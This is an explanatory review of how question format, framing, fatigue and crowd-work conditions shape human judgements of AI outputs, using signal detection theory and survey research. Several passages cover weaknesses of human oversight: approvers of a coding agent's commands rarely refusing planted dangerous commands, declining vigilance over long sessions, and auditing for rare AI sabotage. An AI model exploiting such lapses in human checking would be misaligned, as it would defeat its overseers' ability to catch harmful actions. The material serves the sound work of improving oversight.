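# How task format and framing affect human judgements of AI behaviour

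## What raters of AI are asked to do, and what makes a judgement good

People judge the behaviour of AI systems by answering questions about it, such as whether a chatbot's reply is acceptable, which of two summaries is better, or whether a software agent may run a command. Researchers call these people raters, whether they are crowd workers, specialists or ordinary users. Raters' judgements of the same AI output can change with the response format or the framing of the question. The response format is the form an answer must take, such as yes or no, a score, a choice between two items, or a probability. The framing is the wording, purpose and stakes of the task as presented to the rater. These effects are a problem because people usually collect judgements to learn about the AI rather than the questionnaire.

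### Where the judgements go

Some judgements become training data. Raters choose between a model's outputs, the developer trains a second model (a reward model) on their choices, and the reward model then scores the first model's outputs as it learns. Anthropic writes in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it engages crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behaviour). A model may learn a mistake in its training data and repeat it to people who never saw the original question.

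Raters also evaluate finished models, so that a developer can compare versions or a hospital can decide whether to use one. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review by researchers at Tufts University and the US Army's Soldier Center, treats this work as measurement, with instruments that can be well or badly made. It criticises studies for often taking the raters' labels as the truth and seldom showing that the labels are consistent or valid.

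The remaining use is approval, in which a person rules on an AI's decision or action, ideally before it does harm. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines such oversight as a deliberate activity in which someone monitors the system and intervenes when necessary. Under this definition, oversight is effective when it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Merely having a person there is not enough, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) likewise warned that adding a human to an automated decision does not in itself ensure better outcomes.

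### One reply in four formats

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a short history of penicillin. The reply is three clear paragraphs long, and its only error is dating the Nobel Prize that Alexander Fleming shared with Howard Florey and Ernst Chain to 1943 instead of 1945. A rater likes the reply but has a faint sense that something about the dates is wrong.

A rater who has a faint doubt about an otherwise good reply will probably say yes if the question is "Is this reply acceptable, yes or no?" The rater can only reject the whole reply or ignore the doubt, and the doubt seems too small to justify rejecting three good paragraphs.

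On a scale from 1 to 7, the rater might give a 6. A reader cannot tell whether the rater took off a point for the doubt about the date or for a dull opening sentence. Another rater with the same opinion might have given a 5.

In a comparison task, the rater sees the same reply next to a second one that is clumsily written but gives the right year. The rater may prefer the better prose, and the false reply is then recorded as the winner. Or the rater may notice that one reply says 1943 and the other 1945, and check the date, which the first reply alone would not have prompted. The choice also doesn't show whether the winning reply is good enough to use.

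Finally, a rater could estimate how likely it is that the reply contains a factual error. An answer of "perhaps 25%" preserves the rater's doubt as a number, which a developer could use to choose replies for checking. But the question has changed along with the format, from whether the reply is acceptable to whether it contains a factual error. This happens easily, and an experiment meant to isolate the effect of format has to keep the question the same.

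Framing can affect a judgement even when the format stays the same. For example, a yes-or-no question might change from "Is this reply acceptable?" to "Could this reply go into a school textbook as it stands?" The reply and the rater's knowledge of Nobel Prizes are the same, but a faint doubt about a date now seems like a decent reason to say no.

### Accuracy and consistency

Accuracy is the share of judgements that match a known correct answer. Consistency is how closely judgements of the same item agree, whether they come from different raters or from one rater at two times. Consistency is easier to measure because it needs no answer key, but consistent judgements are not necessarily accurate.

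If five raters all accept the penicillin reply, they agree perfectly but are all wrong. Such cases are not unusual, because raters tend to share the weaknesses that mislead them. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, draw on psychological research in which people more readily believed statements that were easy to process. Language models write fluently, which makes their errors easier to believe. Of 19 papers that Elangovan and colleagues sampled from leading medical journals, 9 had used scales of personal impression to assess whether a model's output was factually correct and complete. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* points out that raters may also consistently prefer longer replies, even where length has nothing to do with correctness.

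Checking raters against an answer key is imperfect because keys also contain mistakes. If 5 of 100 keyed answers are wrong, a rater who makes no mistakes scores 95%, and a rater who shares the key-makers' misconceptions can score higher.

Raw agreement has a further defect, which is that it flatters raters whenever one answer dominates. Let two raters each accept 90 of 100 replies and object to 10. If they did so at random, they would still agree on about 82 replies, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

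κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If the two raters agree on 90 replies, κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can handle more than two raters, missing data, and scales on which a 6 is closer to a 7 than to a 1.

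A low value of either statistic can reflect unclear guidelines rather than bad raters. Elangovan and colleagues suggest testing the guidelines by having experts apply them independently and computing kappa. Their example is the question "Is there a dog in this image?", which seems plain but becomes ambiguous when the image shows a wolf or only half a dog.

Test–retest consistency is how closely a rater's judgements agree when they judge the same item again after an interval. Elangovan and colleagues cite research on recommender systems (software that suggests products or films) in which 65% of users changed their rating when they rated an item again, even within a short time. Such ratings are matters of taste, so one should not apply the figure to judgements of factual errors. Very high and very low ratings were more stable than those in between, and this pattern may apply more widely. If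 it holds for AI outputs, judgements of middling replies will be the least stable.

Many questions have no correct answer, such as whether a letter of condolence is tactful or a joke is offensive. Judgements on these questions can still be better or worse. One test is whether the rater reaches the same verdict on a second reading, and another is whether the verdict stays the same after changes that ought not to matter, such as swapping which of two letters is on the left. It also matters whom the raters are supposed to represent. If 60% of the public would find a joke offensive, a panel that unanimously clears it misrepresents the public, even though no member has made a mistake.

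For such cases, *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends comparing whole distributions of ratings rather than averages. One suitable measure is the Earth Mover's Distance, which reflects how many ratings would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. But when raters disagree about whether two drugs are dangerous together, or whether a legal citation exists, the review sensibly treats the disagreement as a warning and recommends leaving the case to experts.

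Sometimes raters' opinions can't show which option works better, and their performance has to be measured instead. Elangovan and colleagues describe an older experiment in which participants preferred a two-level computer menu to a one-level menu, although they were much faster and made fewer errors with the one-level menu. The participants correctly reported what they liked, but anyone who used their preference to decide which menu worked better would have picked the wrong one.

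### What a rater can see, and when a rater objects

Even with a perfect answer key, an accuracy score combines how well a rater can tell flawed outputs from sound ones with how readily the rater objects. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, measures them separately. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to detecting inaccurate and unfair AI outputs, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) uses it to score people who check an AI's draft for errors.

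The theory supposes that each output gives the rater some inner impression of wrongness. Flawed outputs give a stronger impression on average, but the two ranges overlap, so that some sound outputs seem more suspicious than some flawed ones. The rater objects whenever the impression passes a certain threshold, the criterion. Two proportions then describe the results. The hit rate, H, is the share of flawed outputs to which the rater objects; the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound outputs to which the rater objects. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

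d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average flawed output and the average sound one on the rater's inner scale. A d′ of 0 means that the rater cannot tell them apart. The position of the rater's threshold relative to the midpoint between those two averages is c, which is positive for a lenient rater, who needs a lot of evidence before objecting, and negative for a suspicious one.

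In a set of 100 outputs, 20 are flawed. Rater A objects to 14 of the flawed outputs and 8 of the 80 sound ones, so H = 0.70 and F = 0.10. The z values are 0.524 and −1.282, which give d′ ≈ 1.81 and c ≈ 0.38. Rater B has the same d′ but a threshold exactly at the midpoint, so H ≈ 0.82 and F ≈ 0.18. For comparison, the table also includes a rater who approves every output without reading it.

| Rater | Flaws caught (of 20) | Sound outputs rejected (of 80) | Accuracy | d′ | c |
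|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 8 | 86% | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| B | 16.3 | 14.7 | 82% | 1.81 | 0 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 80% | 0 (by convention) | undefined |

Rater A is more accurate than rater B but no more perceptive. A scores four points higher because A objects less often, and objections in this batch are usually mistaken. The person who approves everything scores only two points lower than B.

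A new format can change a rater's accuracy without changing their ability to tell flawed outputs from sound ones. Suppose that A and B are one person, before and after a change of format. With the same ability as before, the rater now catches about two more flaws but rejects about seven more sound outputs, so their accuracy falls. A developer who looked only at accuracy would wrongly conclude that the new format had made the rater worse at spotting errors.

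Which threshold is the right one depends on how common flaws are and on what each kind of mistake costs. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, state the standard rule, which in the present terms reads:

β* = (share sound / share flawed) × (stake on a sound output / stake on a flawed output)

A stake is the difference in value between judging that kind of output correctly and incorrectly. The result, β*, is how many times likelier the rater's impression must be if the output is flawed than if it is sound before objecting is the better choice. In this batch the first ratio is 4. If both mistakes are equally bad, β* is also 4 and the best c is ln(4)/1.81 ≈ 0.77. Accuracy then rises to about 87%, but the rater catches only 11 of the 20 flaws. If missing a flaw is four times as bad as rejecting a sound output, β* falls to 1 and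 the best c is 0, which is the one rater B uses. Maximising accuracy is therefore a poor goal when missing a flaw is the worse mistake, as it usually is in safety work.

Instructions can change a person's threshold without changing their ability to tell cases apart. Stanislaw and Todorov report analyses of jury decisions in which the definition of reasonable doubt affected how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they told the guilty from the innocent. They also describe the discovery in the 1940s that radiologists classified the same X-rays differently, partly because they used different thresholds. Radiologists were later instructed to go through all the images with a low threshold, then re-examine the positive ones with a high threshold. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies this distinction to language models acting as overseers. It aims to test whether an elaborate record of an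 AI's checks makes errors harder to detect (a lower d′) or makes the overseer readier to reject everything (a lower c).

Raters don't need a threshold when they choose between two outputs side by side. If every pair has one flawed and one sound output, the rater only has to pick the more suspicious one. The expected accuracy is then Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z and converts a position on the curve back into a proportion. For a d′ of 1.81, that is 90%. The same rater, with the same ability to tell flawed outputs from sound ones, would therefore score 82%, 86% or 90% depending on the threshold and the format.

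These figures assume that impressions of flawed and sound outputs both follow normal curves with equal spread. Stanislaw and Todorov consider equal spread especially doubtful, and yes-or-no data cannot show whether it holds. Graded scores can help because each boundary between neighbouring scores on a 1–7 scale acts as a separate threshold, so one set of ratings yields six pairs of H and F.

Both rates are necessary, but only one is available in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which concerns a coding agent that used to ask its users before it ran many commands. Users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. A plan is also a different thing to judge, so format may not explain the whole gap. Anthropic then paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and swapped one prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6%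 of the testers refused it. Anthropic published this in support of an automatic check that replaces the prompts, so it had an interest in the result, but the set-up is simple and the number is very low.

The article gives the testers' hit rate but not their false-alarm rate. If they refused harmless commands about 3% of the time, the rate at which ordinary users refuse prompts, d′ would be roughly 0.8 and c roughly 1.5. They would then have been both poor at recognising danger and extremely reluctant to refuse. With the same sensitivity and a neutral threshold, they would have stopped about 65% of the dangerous commands, but also about 35% of the harmless ones, which is more than programmers would tolerate for long. These figures are only a rough guide because the 3% rate comes from different people doing different work.

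The testers' refusals also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Factory inspectors show a similar decline over a shift, which Stanislaw and Todorov attribute mostly to a change in the inspectors' threshold for reporting a fault. If the same is true of the testers, training them to recognise dangerous commands would do little to prevent the decline. Peh and colleagues, whose institute is developing a commercial test of AI skills, guard against the opposite problem of flagging too much. They mix true but surprising statements with the planted errors, because if only hits counted, a candidate could score well by flagging everything.

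### When the AI knows more than the rater

All of this matters more when it is hard for anyone better informed to check the raters' work. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built part of its research agenda around this case. AISI's *Cognitive Science* assumes that the model has more expertise than the people judging it, that the quality of its outputs is knowable in theory even if nobody can see it immediately, and that raters' preferences shape the model's training. Its example is computer code that human judges cannot assess just by reading it. The general problem, which researchers call scalable oversight, is how to reward good behaviour correctly when people can no longer judge it efficiently.

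AISI worries most about systematic error, which it attributes to causes including limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. Random errors tend to cancel out over many judgements, but when most raters err in the same direction, the error remains and the model learns it.

Several of AISI's research questions are about the form of the task. It asks whether training would improve if raters stated their confidence and developers gave confident answers more weight. It also asks whether raters do better if they discuss an output before they score it, or if they can question the model, and whether they ignore an AI assistant's advice or follow it uncritically. For auditors looking for rare sabotage, AISI wants ways to sustain attention when nearly all the work they check is fine.

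The institute also calls for experiments with human subjects on whether small changes to the inputs of an oversight procedure drastically change its results. It says it knows of no earlier work on this. Rewording a question, as in the textbook version of the penicillin task, is one such small change.

AISI also considers how long raters should spend on each judgement. Longer reflection may improve each judgement, but it leaves the developer with fewer of them. The best policy for a rater would be to decide quickly on both the very easy items and the very hard ones. AISI still considers it an open question whether people who judge AI outputs divide their effort this way.

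## Cognitive load and effort, and how crowd studies measure them

To learn how raters divide their effort, AISI needs a way to measure it, which is difficult. Many experiments on format and framing use crowd workers, who do small paid tasks through online platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Researchers don't see these workers at work, and a quick answer could mean that the question was easy, that the rater was practised or bored, or that a chatbot wrote the answer.

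### Load, effort and fatigue

Cognitive load is the demand a task places on attention and working memory, and effort is the attention and time a rater chooses to give it. Checking every date in the penicillin reply is demanding whether or not the rater does it. Researchers often don't separate the two. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, cite a review that found 68 definitions of mental workload, some concerning the task, some the person's effort and some the person's performance.

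*Understanding mental fatigue and its detection* defines mental fatigue as a state of tiredness that follows long periods of demanding mental activity. *Feeling the force* describes a model in which the effort a person needs depends on both the task and what it takes to stay in a fit state to do it. A tired rater therefore needs more effort for the sixtieth reply than for the first, even if the replies are equally hard. *Physiological Predictors of Operator Performance* also separates the effort people invest from the effort they feel. The two usually rise and fall together in studies of workload but not in studies of fatigue, so a tired rater may feel more strain while putting in less effort.

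Accuracy alone doesn't measure cognitive load, because people often work harder when a task gets harder. Two formats can therefore produce equally good judgements but require very different amounts of effort from raters. High load may also reduce agreement between raters. Elangovan and colleagues cite research in which raters agreed less on demanding tasks, and note that even giving a score from 1 to 5 can be demanding.

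### Satisficing

Some survey respondents settle for an acceptable answer when a good one would take more work than they want to do. The psychologist Jon Krosnick described this behaviour in 1991 and called it satisficing. To answer well, a person has to understand the question, search memory for relevant information, combine it into a judgement and fit that judgement to the options offered. Some respondents who satisfice hurry through the search and the judgement, and others skip both. Satisficing becomes more likely as the task gets harder, and less likely as the respondent's ability and motivation increase.

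Signs of satisficing include giving every item in a list the same score (straight-lining), choosing the first option that seems reasonable, agreeing with whatever statement is presented, preferring to leave things as they are, and answering "don't know". When someone judges AI outputs, agreeing by default means accepting the reply or letting the software agent run its command.

None of these signs is conclusive, since six replies in a row may all deserve a 5. Random ordering helps with one of them, a preference for the left-hand reply. If raters keep favouring the left when a computer places the replies at random, the preference can't be about quality. In *Position*, a paper about the human feedback used to train AI, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recommend random ordering for detecting satisficing.

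Satisficing can also look like a loss of ability. Rater A from the earlier example catches 70% of flawed outputs and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones. Suppose A starts reading only every second output and accepts the rest unread. The two rates fall to 35% and 5%. A now catches 7 of the 20 flaws instead of 14, but accuracy falls only from 86% to 83%. Sensitivity (d′) appears to fall from 1.81 to 1.26, and the criterion (c) rises from 0.38 to about 1.0. A researcher would conclude that A had become less perceptive and more lenient, although A still judges the outputs they read exactly as before.

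### The NASA-TLX

The most popular questionnaire about workload is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which NASA researchers developed for aviation. After a task, people use scales from 0 to 100 to rate its mental demand, its physical demand, the time pressure, their own performance, how hard they had to work and how frustrated they felt. In the original version, they also pick the scale that matters more to the workload in each of the 15 possible pairs. The number of times they pick a scale becomes its weight. Many researchers now skip this step and take a plain average of the ratings. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, found 29 studies that compared the two versions. The plain average was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest. Hart, who co-developed the questionnaire, concluded that users could choose either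 version.

The main problem for research on raters is that the total score combines load and effort. A careful rater may report high mental demand and effort, while one who skims may report little of either. A format that encourages skimming could therefore score lower and look easier. Analysing the six scales separately would help if people could distinguish demand from effort, but Babaei and colleagues found that these two scales had the most overlap with the other scales.

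Their experiment also gives reason to doubt the total. They had 98 people on Prolific type sentences with only the space bar, pressing it when the software highlighted the right group of letters. The highlight moved every second for some participants and every half second for the rest. The faster version was clearly harder, since people needed about 12 steps per character instead of 6. Yet the average workload score was 48 for the faster version and 52 for the slower one, a difference small enough to be chance.

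However, each person tried only one speed and may have judged it by their own standard. Hart warns that people adjust their use of the scale to what they experience in the experiment, and recommends giving them examples as reference points. The questionnaire is probably safer when the same people try both formats. The difficulty of the first task hardly affected ratings of the second when Babaei and colleagues put an easy or a hard memory task before the typing (49.9 and 50.6 for the typing).

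Boring work can also produce high workload scores. Hart mentions that vigilance tasks, in which people watch for rare events, seem undemanding but can have an extremely high workload. An auditor looking for sabotage in mostly harmless code is doing this kind of task. There is also no accepted score above which workload is too high.

A shorter alternative is a single question about how much mental effort a person invested, with answers from 1 (very, very low) to 9 (very, very high). *Timing and Frequency of Mental Effort Measurement* describes this scale and argues for measuring effort repeatedly. Raters could answer the question after every block of items, so that researchers could see whether effort declines during a session. The answers are still self-reports, and people who are paid to be careful have a reason to report high effort.

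### Behaviour and test items

Response time is easy to record, and very short times suggest carelessness, but many careless people are not especially quick. *Generative AI-related academic misconduct among medical students*, a survey from 2026, received 421 questionnaires and rejected 62. Of those rejected, 27 took less than two minutes, another 32 failed an item that told people which answer to give, and 3 more had uniform answers. A time limit alone would have missed 35 of the 62. Long times are also hard to interpret, because the rater may have been checking a fact or taking a break.

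Clicks and scrolling give some idea of how a rater spent their time. Opening a cited source is decent evidence that the rater tried to check a claim, although a rater who already knows whether the claim is true has no need to open it. Scrolling to the end of a reply shows that the text appeared on the screen, but not that the rater read it.

People may drop out because a task is exhausting, but also because it is dull, badly paid or broken. Of the 188 people who started Babaei and colleagues' experiment, 100 finished. The software ended the session of anyone who failed an attention check, so not all of the other 88 gave up.

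An attention check is an item that anyone who reads it should get right, such as "Choose 'strongly disagree' here." Passing shows that the rater read that item, but not that they took care over their other judgements. Regular crowd workers have also seen many such checks. *Quo Vadis, HCOMP?* (Oppenlaender, Gadiraju and Hosio, 2025), a review of 12 years of crowdsourcing research, cites evidence that crowd workers pay more attention to these checks than other groups of research subjects do.

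Gold items, which have known answers, are closer to the real work, but a wrong answer can still mean either that the rater didn't look or that they didn't know. The difficulty of the gold items also matters. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) took its four test questions from items on which earlier raters had agreed very strongly. This is a sensible way to check that people understand the labels, but it can't test how they handle difficult cases. Oppenlaender and colleagues also cite a demonstration that workers can game gold items.

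Repeated items test whether a rater gives the same answer twice. Ghafouri and colleagues treat frequent changes as a sign that a rater may have had no real opinion. Consistent answers don't show that a rater had one, because a rater who accepts everything never changes an answer, and others may remember their first answer.

### Eight seconds per item

Suppose a rater spends eight seconds on each reply and accepts nearly all of them. If each reply is 200 words long, the rater can't have read them, since most adults would need about 50 seconds. But eight seconds is enough to read a single sentence, so with replies that short, researchers can't tell from the time alone whether the task was easy or the rater was careless.

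The best second measure is a set of gold items that look like the rest of the work, half of them with planted errors that raters would notice only by reading. With 12 such items, a rater who accepts everything gets 6 right, whereas that rater would get a perfect score if none of the items had errors. A rater who guesses at random has a 2% chance of getting 10 or more right. A rater who gets 11 right while spending eight seconds on each is almost certainly reading, and finds the task easy. Four gold items would be too few, because one random guesser in 16 would get them all right.

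A rater may score low because they weren't trying or because the errors were too hard for them to catch. To find out which, the researcher can disable the answer buttons for 30 seconds on some items. If the rater catches many more errors on those items, the problem was probably effort. If the score doesn't change, the rater may lack the knowledge, or may not have used the 30 seconds to check the item. Planting a few easy errors would help distinguish these two cases, because a rater who is trying should catch them.

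| Second measure | Careful rater, easy task | Careless rater who accepts everything | Careful rater, task too hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy planted errors | Catches nearly all | Catches none | Catches most |
| Typical planted errors | Catches most | Catches none | Catches few |
| Time on longer replies | Longer | About the same | Longer, unless the rater gives up |
| Repeated items | Mostly the same answers | Always the same answers | Answers often change |
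| Standard attention check | Passes | May pass from habit | Passes |

The NASA-TLX would do little to distinguish the careful rater with an easy task from the careless rater, because both could truthfully report a low workload.

### An experiment on format

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people spot factual errors better with a yes-or-no question or a 1–7 scale. They take 20 chatbot replies and make a second version of each that differs only in a planted error, such as 1943 for 1945. Each rater sees one version of every reply, 10 with the error and 10 without. *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen* used similar material, giving all its participants the same AI-written report of about 1,200 words. The report contained 12 planted errors: four fabricated citations, four logical fallacies and four conclusions that the evidence didn't support. The researchers could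 verify every error without relying on raters' opinions.

Both formats have to ask about the same thing. One group answers whether the reply contains a factual error, and the other rates from 1 to 7 how sure they are that it does. If the second group rated overall quality instead, the experiment would compare two questions as well as two formats. A computer randomly assigns people to a format after they accept the task, so both groups respond to the same advertisement and offer of pay.

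*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) took several of these precautions, although it varied the labelling task and not the format. It randomly assigned 165 crowd workers to tasks from 14 published papers, gave each person only 20 texts to limit fatigue, and registered its hypotheses in advance. The crowd workers agreed less with the human coders than AI models did.

The two formats also need a common measure of success, since a score of 5 out of 7 is neither right nor wrong. One candidate is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen flawed reply gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counted as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement. In a side-by-side choice between a flawed and a sound reply, it is the share of correct choices.

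A yes-or-no format produces many ties, which can lower a rater's score. Rater A's yes-or-no answers give (0.70 + 0.90)/2 = 0.80, but the normal-curve model from signal detection gives the same rater 0.90. The lower number measures how much information the answers carry, and the higher one measures how well the rater can tell the replies apart. Researchers should choose between them before seeing the data, because the measure that gives 0.80 favours graded scales even if they don't make raters more perceptive.

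Sample size also needs settling beforehand, or a researcher could keep recruiting until a difference happened to appear. The usual formula for comparing the average scores of two groups, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/δ)²

Here n is the number of raters per format, s is the standard deviation of raters' scores, and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. If s is 15 percentage points and δ is 5, each format needs about 140 raters. Babaei and colleagues cite an average sample of 20 for studies at a leading conference on human–computer interaction. An experiment that split 20 people evenly between two formats could reliably detect only differences of about 19 points or more.

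Some data will be unusable. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) had to discard data from 23 of its 41 crowd workers, which raised the cost of 100 usable answers from $40.98 to $93.33. At that rate, a researcher who needed 280 usable raters would have to recruit about 640. Exclusion rules should also be ones that the task format can't affect. People can answer yes-or-no questions faster than graded ones, so a rule that removed everyone who answered in under five seconds might remove a larger share of careful raters from the yes-or-no group than from the graded group, making the two groups incomparable.

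The 280 raters would produce 5,600 judgements, but these are not 5,600 independent pieces of evidence, because some raters are better than others. If two judgements by the same rater have a correlation of 0.1, the whole set is worth about 1,900 independent judgements. Some planted errors are also easier to find than others. A mixed-effects model allows for both:

log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁ × format + uᵣ + vᵢ

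The term uᵣ is how much better or worse rater r is than average, vᵢ is how much easier or harder item i is than average, and β₁ is the effect of the format. This model suits yes-or-no and side-by-side answers. For graded scores, the researcher would model the score itself, with the same rater and item terms. Without the item term, a researcher could mistake a result that depended on a few odd replies for a general effect of format.

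A side-by-side group would need pairs of separately written replies, because placing the two versions of the penicillin reply next to each other would draw attention to the date.

### Self-selection, pay and experience

Crowd workers choose which tasks to accept, so a yes-or-no task and a longer rating task may attract different kinds of people if they are advertised separately. Randomly assigning workers to a format after they accept solves this problem, but they can still drop out. If a tedious format drives away less motivated raters, those who remain will make the format look better than it is. Researchers should therefore report drop-out separately for each format.

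Paying per task rewards speed: at 20 cents per item, a rater who takes a minute on each earns $12 an hour, while one who takes eight seconds earns $90. A flat fee also pays less per hour for slower formats, so a comparison of formats is partly a comparison of hourly pay. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* aimed to pay $12 an hour and raised its fee when the work took longer than expected. Adjusting the fee to the typical time for each format would keep hourly pay roughly equal across formats, though raters could still earn more by rushing.

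Experienced workers are quick partly because they have practised, and they know how to avoid rejection. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* accepted only people with approval ratings of at least 95%, some college education and English as a first language. Such filters improve the data, but the results may not apply to ordinary users who approve an AI agent's actions.

Some participants are unable to do the task. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes people with little English who fill out surveys for money, and a trade in MTurk identification numbers. These participants' poor answers could look like low effort when the main problem is language.

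### Crowd workers who use AI

In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) distinguish participants who get some help from a language model from those who let an AI agent complete the whole study. They add that people can behave differently just because they expect AI to be involved.

Partial help from language models seems to be common in writing tasks. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33–46% of MTurk workers used one to summarise texts. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), put the share at about 30%. It found that asking workers not to use AI and making it inconvenient, for instance by disabling copy and paste, roughly halved that share.

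More recently, Rilla and colleagues found that 45% of participants in a pilot study on Prolific tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. That doesn't prove they used AI, although many of the answers read as if they had. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-written answers, and 28 of the 44 had taken unusually fast completion as a sign of AI use. Nine of the 155 admitted to using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

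People who judge AI outputs usually click an option, so there is no prose to check for signs that a language model wrote it. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose comparing workers' answers with one another and with labels from a language model. Workers who read the replies that the model labels acceptable will tend to object to the same few, whereas those who copied the model will object to none. If workers don't agree with each other beyond what the model's labels explain, they probably added no judgement of their own.

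Standard attention checks rarely catch participants who delegate the whole task to an AI. Westwood (2025) reported in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* that an AI agent passed 99.8% of them. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that researchers designed these checks to catch inattentive humans, and language models are good at following instructions.

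How often agents take part is less certain. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) covers a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not written by a human, but about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. The flagged answers were so poor that they probably came from simple scripted bots, which long predate chatbots. Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detection tool. Westwood objected that outsiders can't test the tool.

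Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found higher rates on seven platforms. The share of respondents who failed at least one of five AI-detection tests ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on MTurk, compared with 2.4% of people who took the survey in person. Their evidence is easier to check because they made their data and materials public. But some of the people they flagged online may only have pasted text or looked up answers, and the tests may miss people who get occasional help from AI. In both studies, MTurk was by far the worst platform. It stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

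AI agents that take part in crowd studies weaken the usual measures of effort. A standard attention check was not among the five tests that worked. Slow answers don't prove human thought either, because the one agent that Zhang, Walatka and colleagues never caught took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for humans. That agent cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1, so it wasn't a practical way to make money. An AI can also be highly accurate on gold items. When the Prolific team gave its survey to three chatbots, the chatbots did better than humans on nearly all measures. An agent can also fill in the NASA-TLX, but its answers wouldn't measure a human's workload.

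Participants may also use AI more in some task formats than in others. Someone who would click yes or no unaided may turn to a chatbot when asked to justify the answer in writing. The group that writes justifications might then catch more errors because of the chatbot. Random assignment wouldn't prevent this, because the difference arises after people are assigned.

The researcher could compare online workers with a small group of supervised raters. If the supervised raters take 40 seconds per reply and catch half the planted errors, while the online workers take 8 seconds and catch nearly all of them, the online workers are probably getting help.

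## Yes-or-no answers, graded scales and stated probabilities

Developers who need verdicts on thousands of AI outputs often ask raters for a plain yes or no. The argument that this makes raters more accurate assumes that choosing between two options takes less mental effort than choosing among seven, that raters give the attention they save to the output, and that closer attention improves their judgements. If any of these assumptions is false, yes-or-no questions may still be cheap and convenient, but they won't make raters more accurate in this way.

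### The case for pass or fail

Practitioners mostly give other reasons for preferring yes-or-no labels. hamel.dev's *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025), an advice page for engineers who work with language models, argues that annotators disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4, choose the middle of the scale when a decision is hard, and waste time debating neighbouring scores. A pass-or-fail label forces them to decide, and engineers can still track gradual improvement by splitting a quality into separate yes-or-no checks, as in a rubric. For example, they can check whether each of five expected facts appears in a reply.

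These reasons come from experience, not experiments, and the usual statistical model contradicts one of them, hamel.dev's claim that detecting a difference takes larger samples with 1–5 ratings than with pass-or-fail labels. If scores follow a normal curve, splitting them at the average into pass and fail discards about 36% of the information, so a comparison needs about 57% more ratings to detect the same small difference. The claim could still be right where raters use the five points so erratically that the extra detail is mostly noise.

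### Time, attention and accuracy

The best evidence for the first premise comes from a survey about fast food. Dolnicar, Grün and Leisch (2011), in *Quick, simple and reliable*, had 148 Australian students judge six restaurant chains on 11 attributes such as "greasy" and "cheap", first with yes-or-no answers and a week later on a six-point scale. The yes-or-no version took four minutes on average, compared with six for the six-point version. About 70% of the students called the yes-or-no version easy, and 45% said the same of the six-point version. The six-point version took longer even though the students had already practised on the yes-or-no version.

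Other results limit this finding. Dolnicar and colleagues cite an earlier study by Preston and Colman in which respondents found six points easier than two, possibly because that questionnaire mixed several formats. Extra options don't necessarily take more time, either. In *Baby Bear* (2024), where crowd workers rated the sentiment of reviews, a single slider was the quickest of the graded formats and among the most consistent. A six-point scale may slow people down because they have to distinguish "applies well" from "applies a little bit", rather than because it has more positions.

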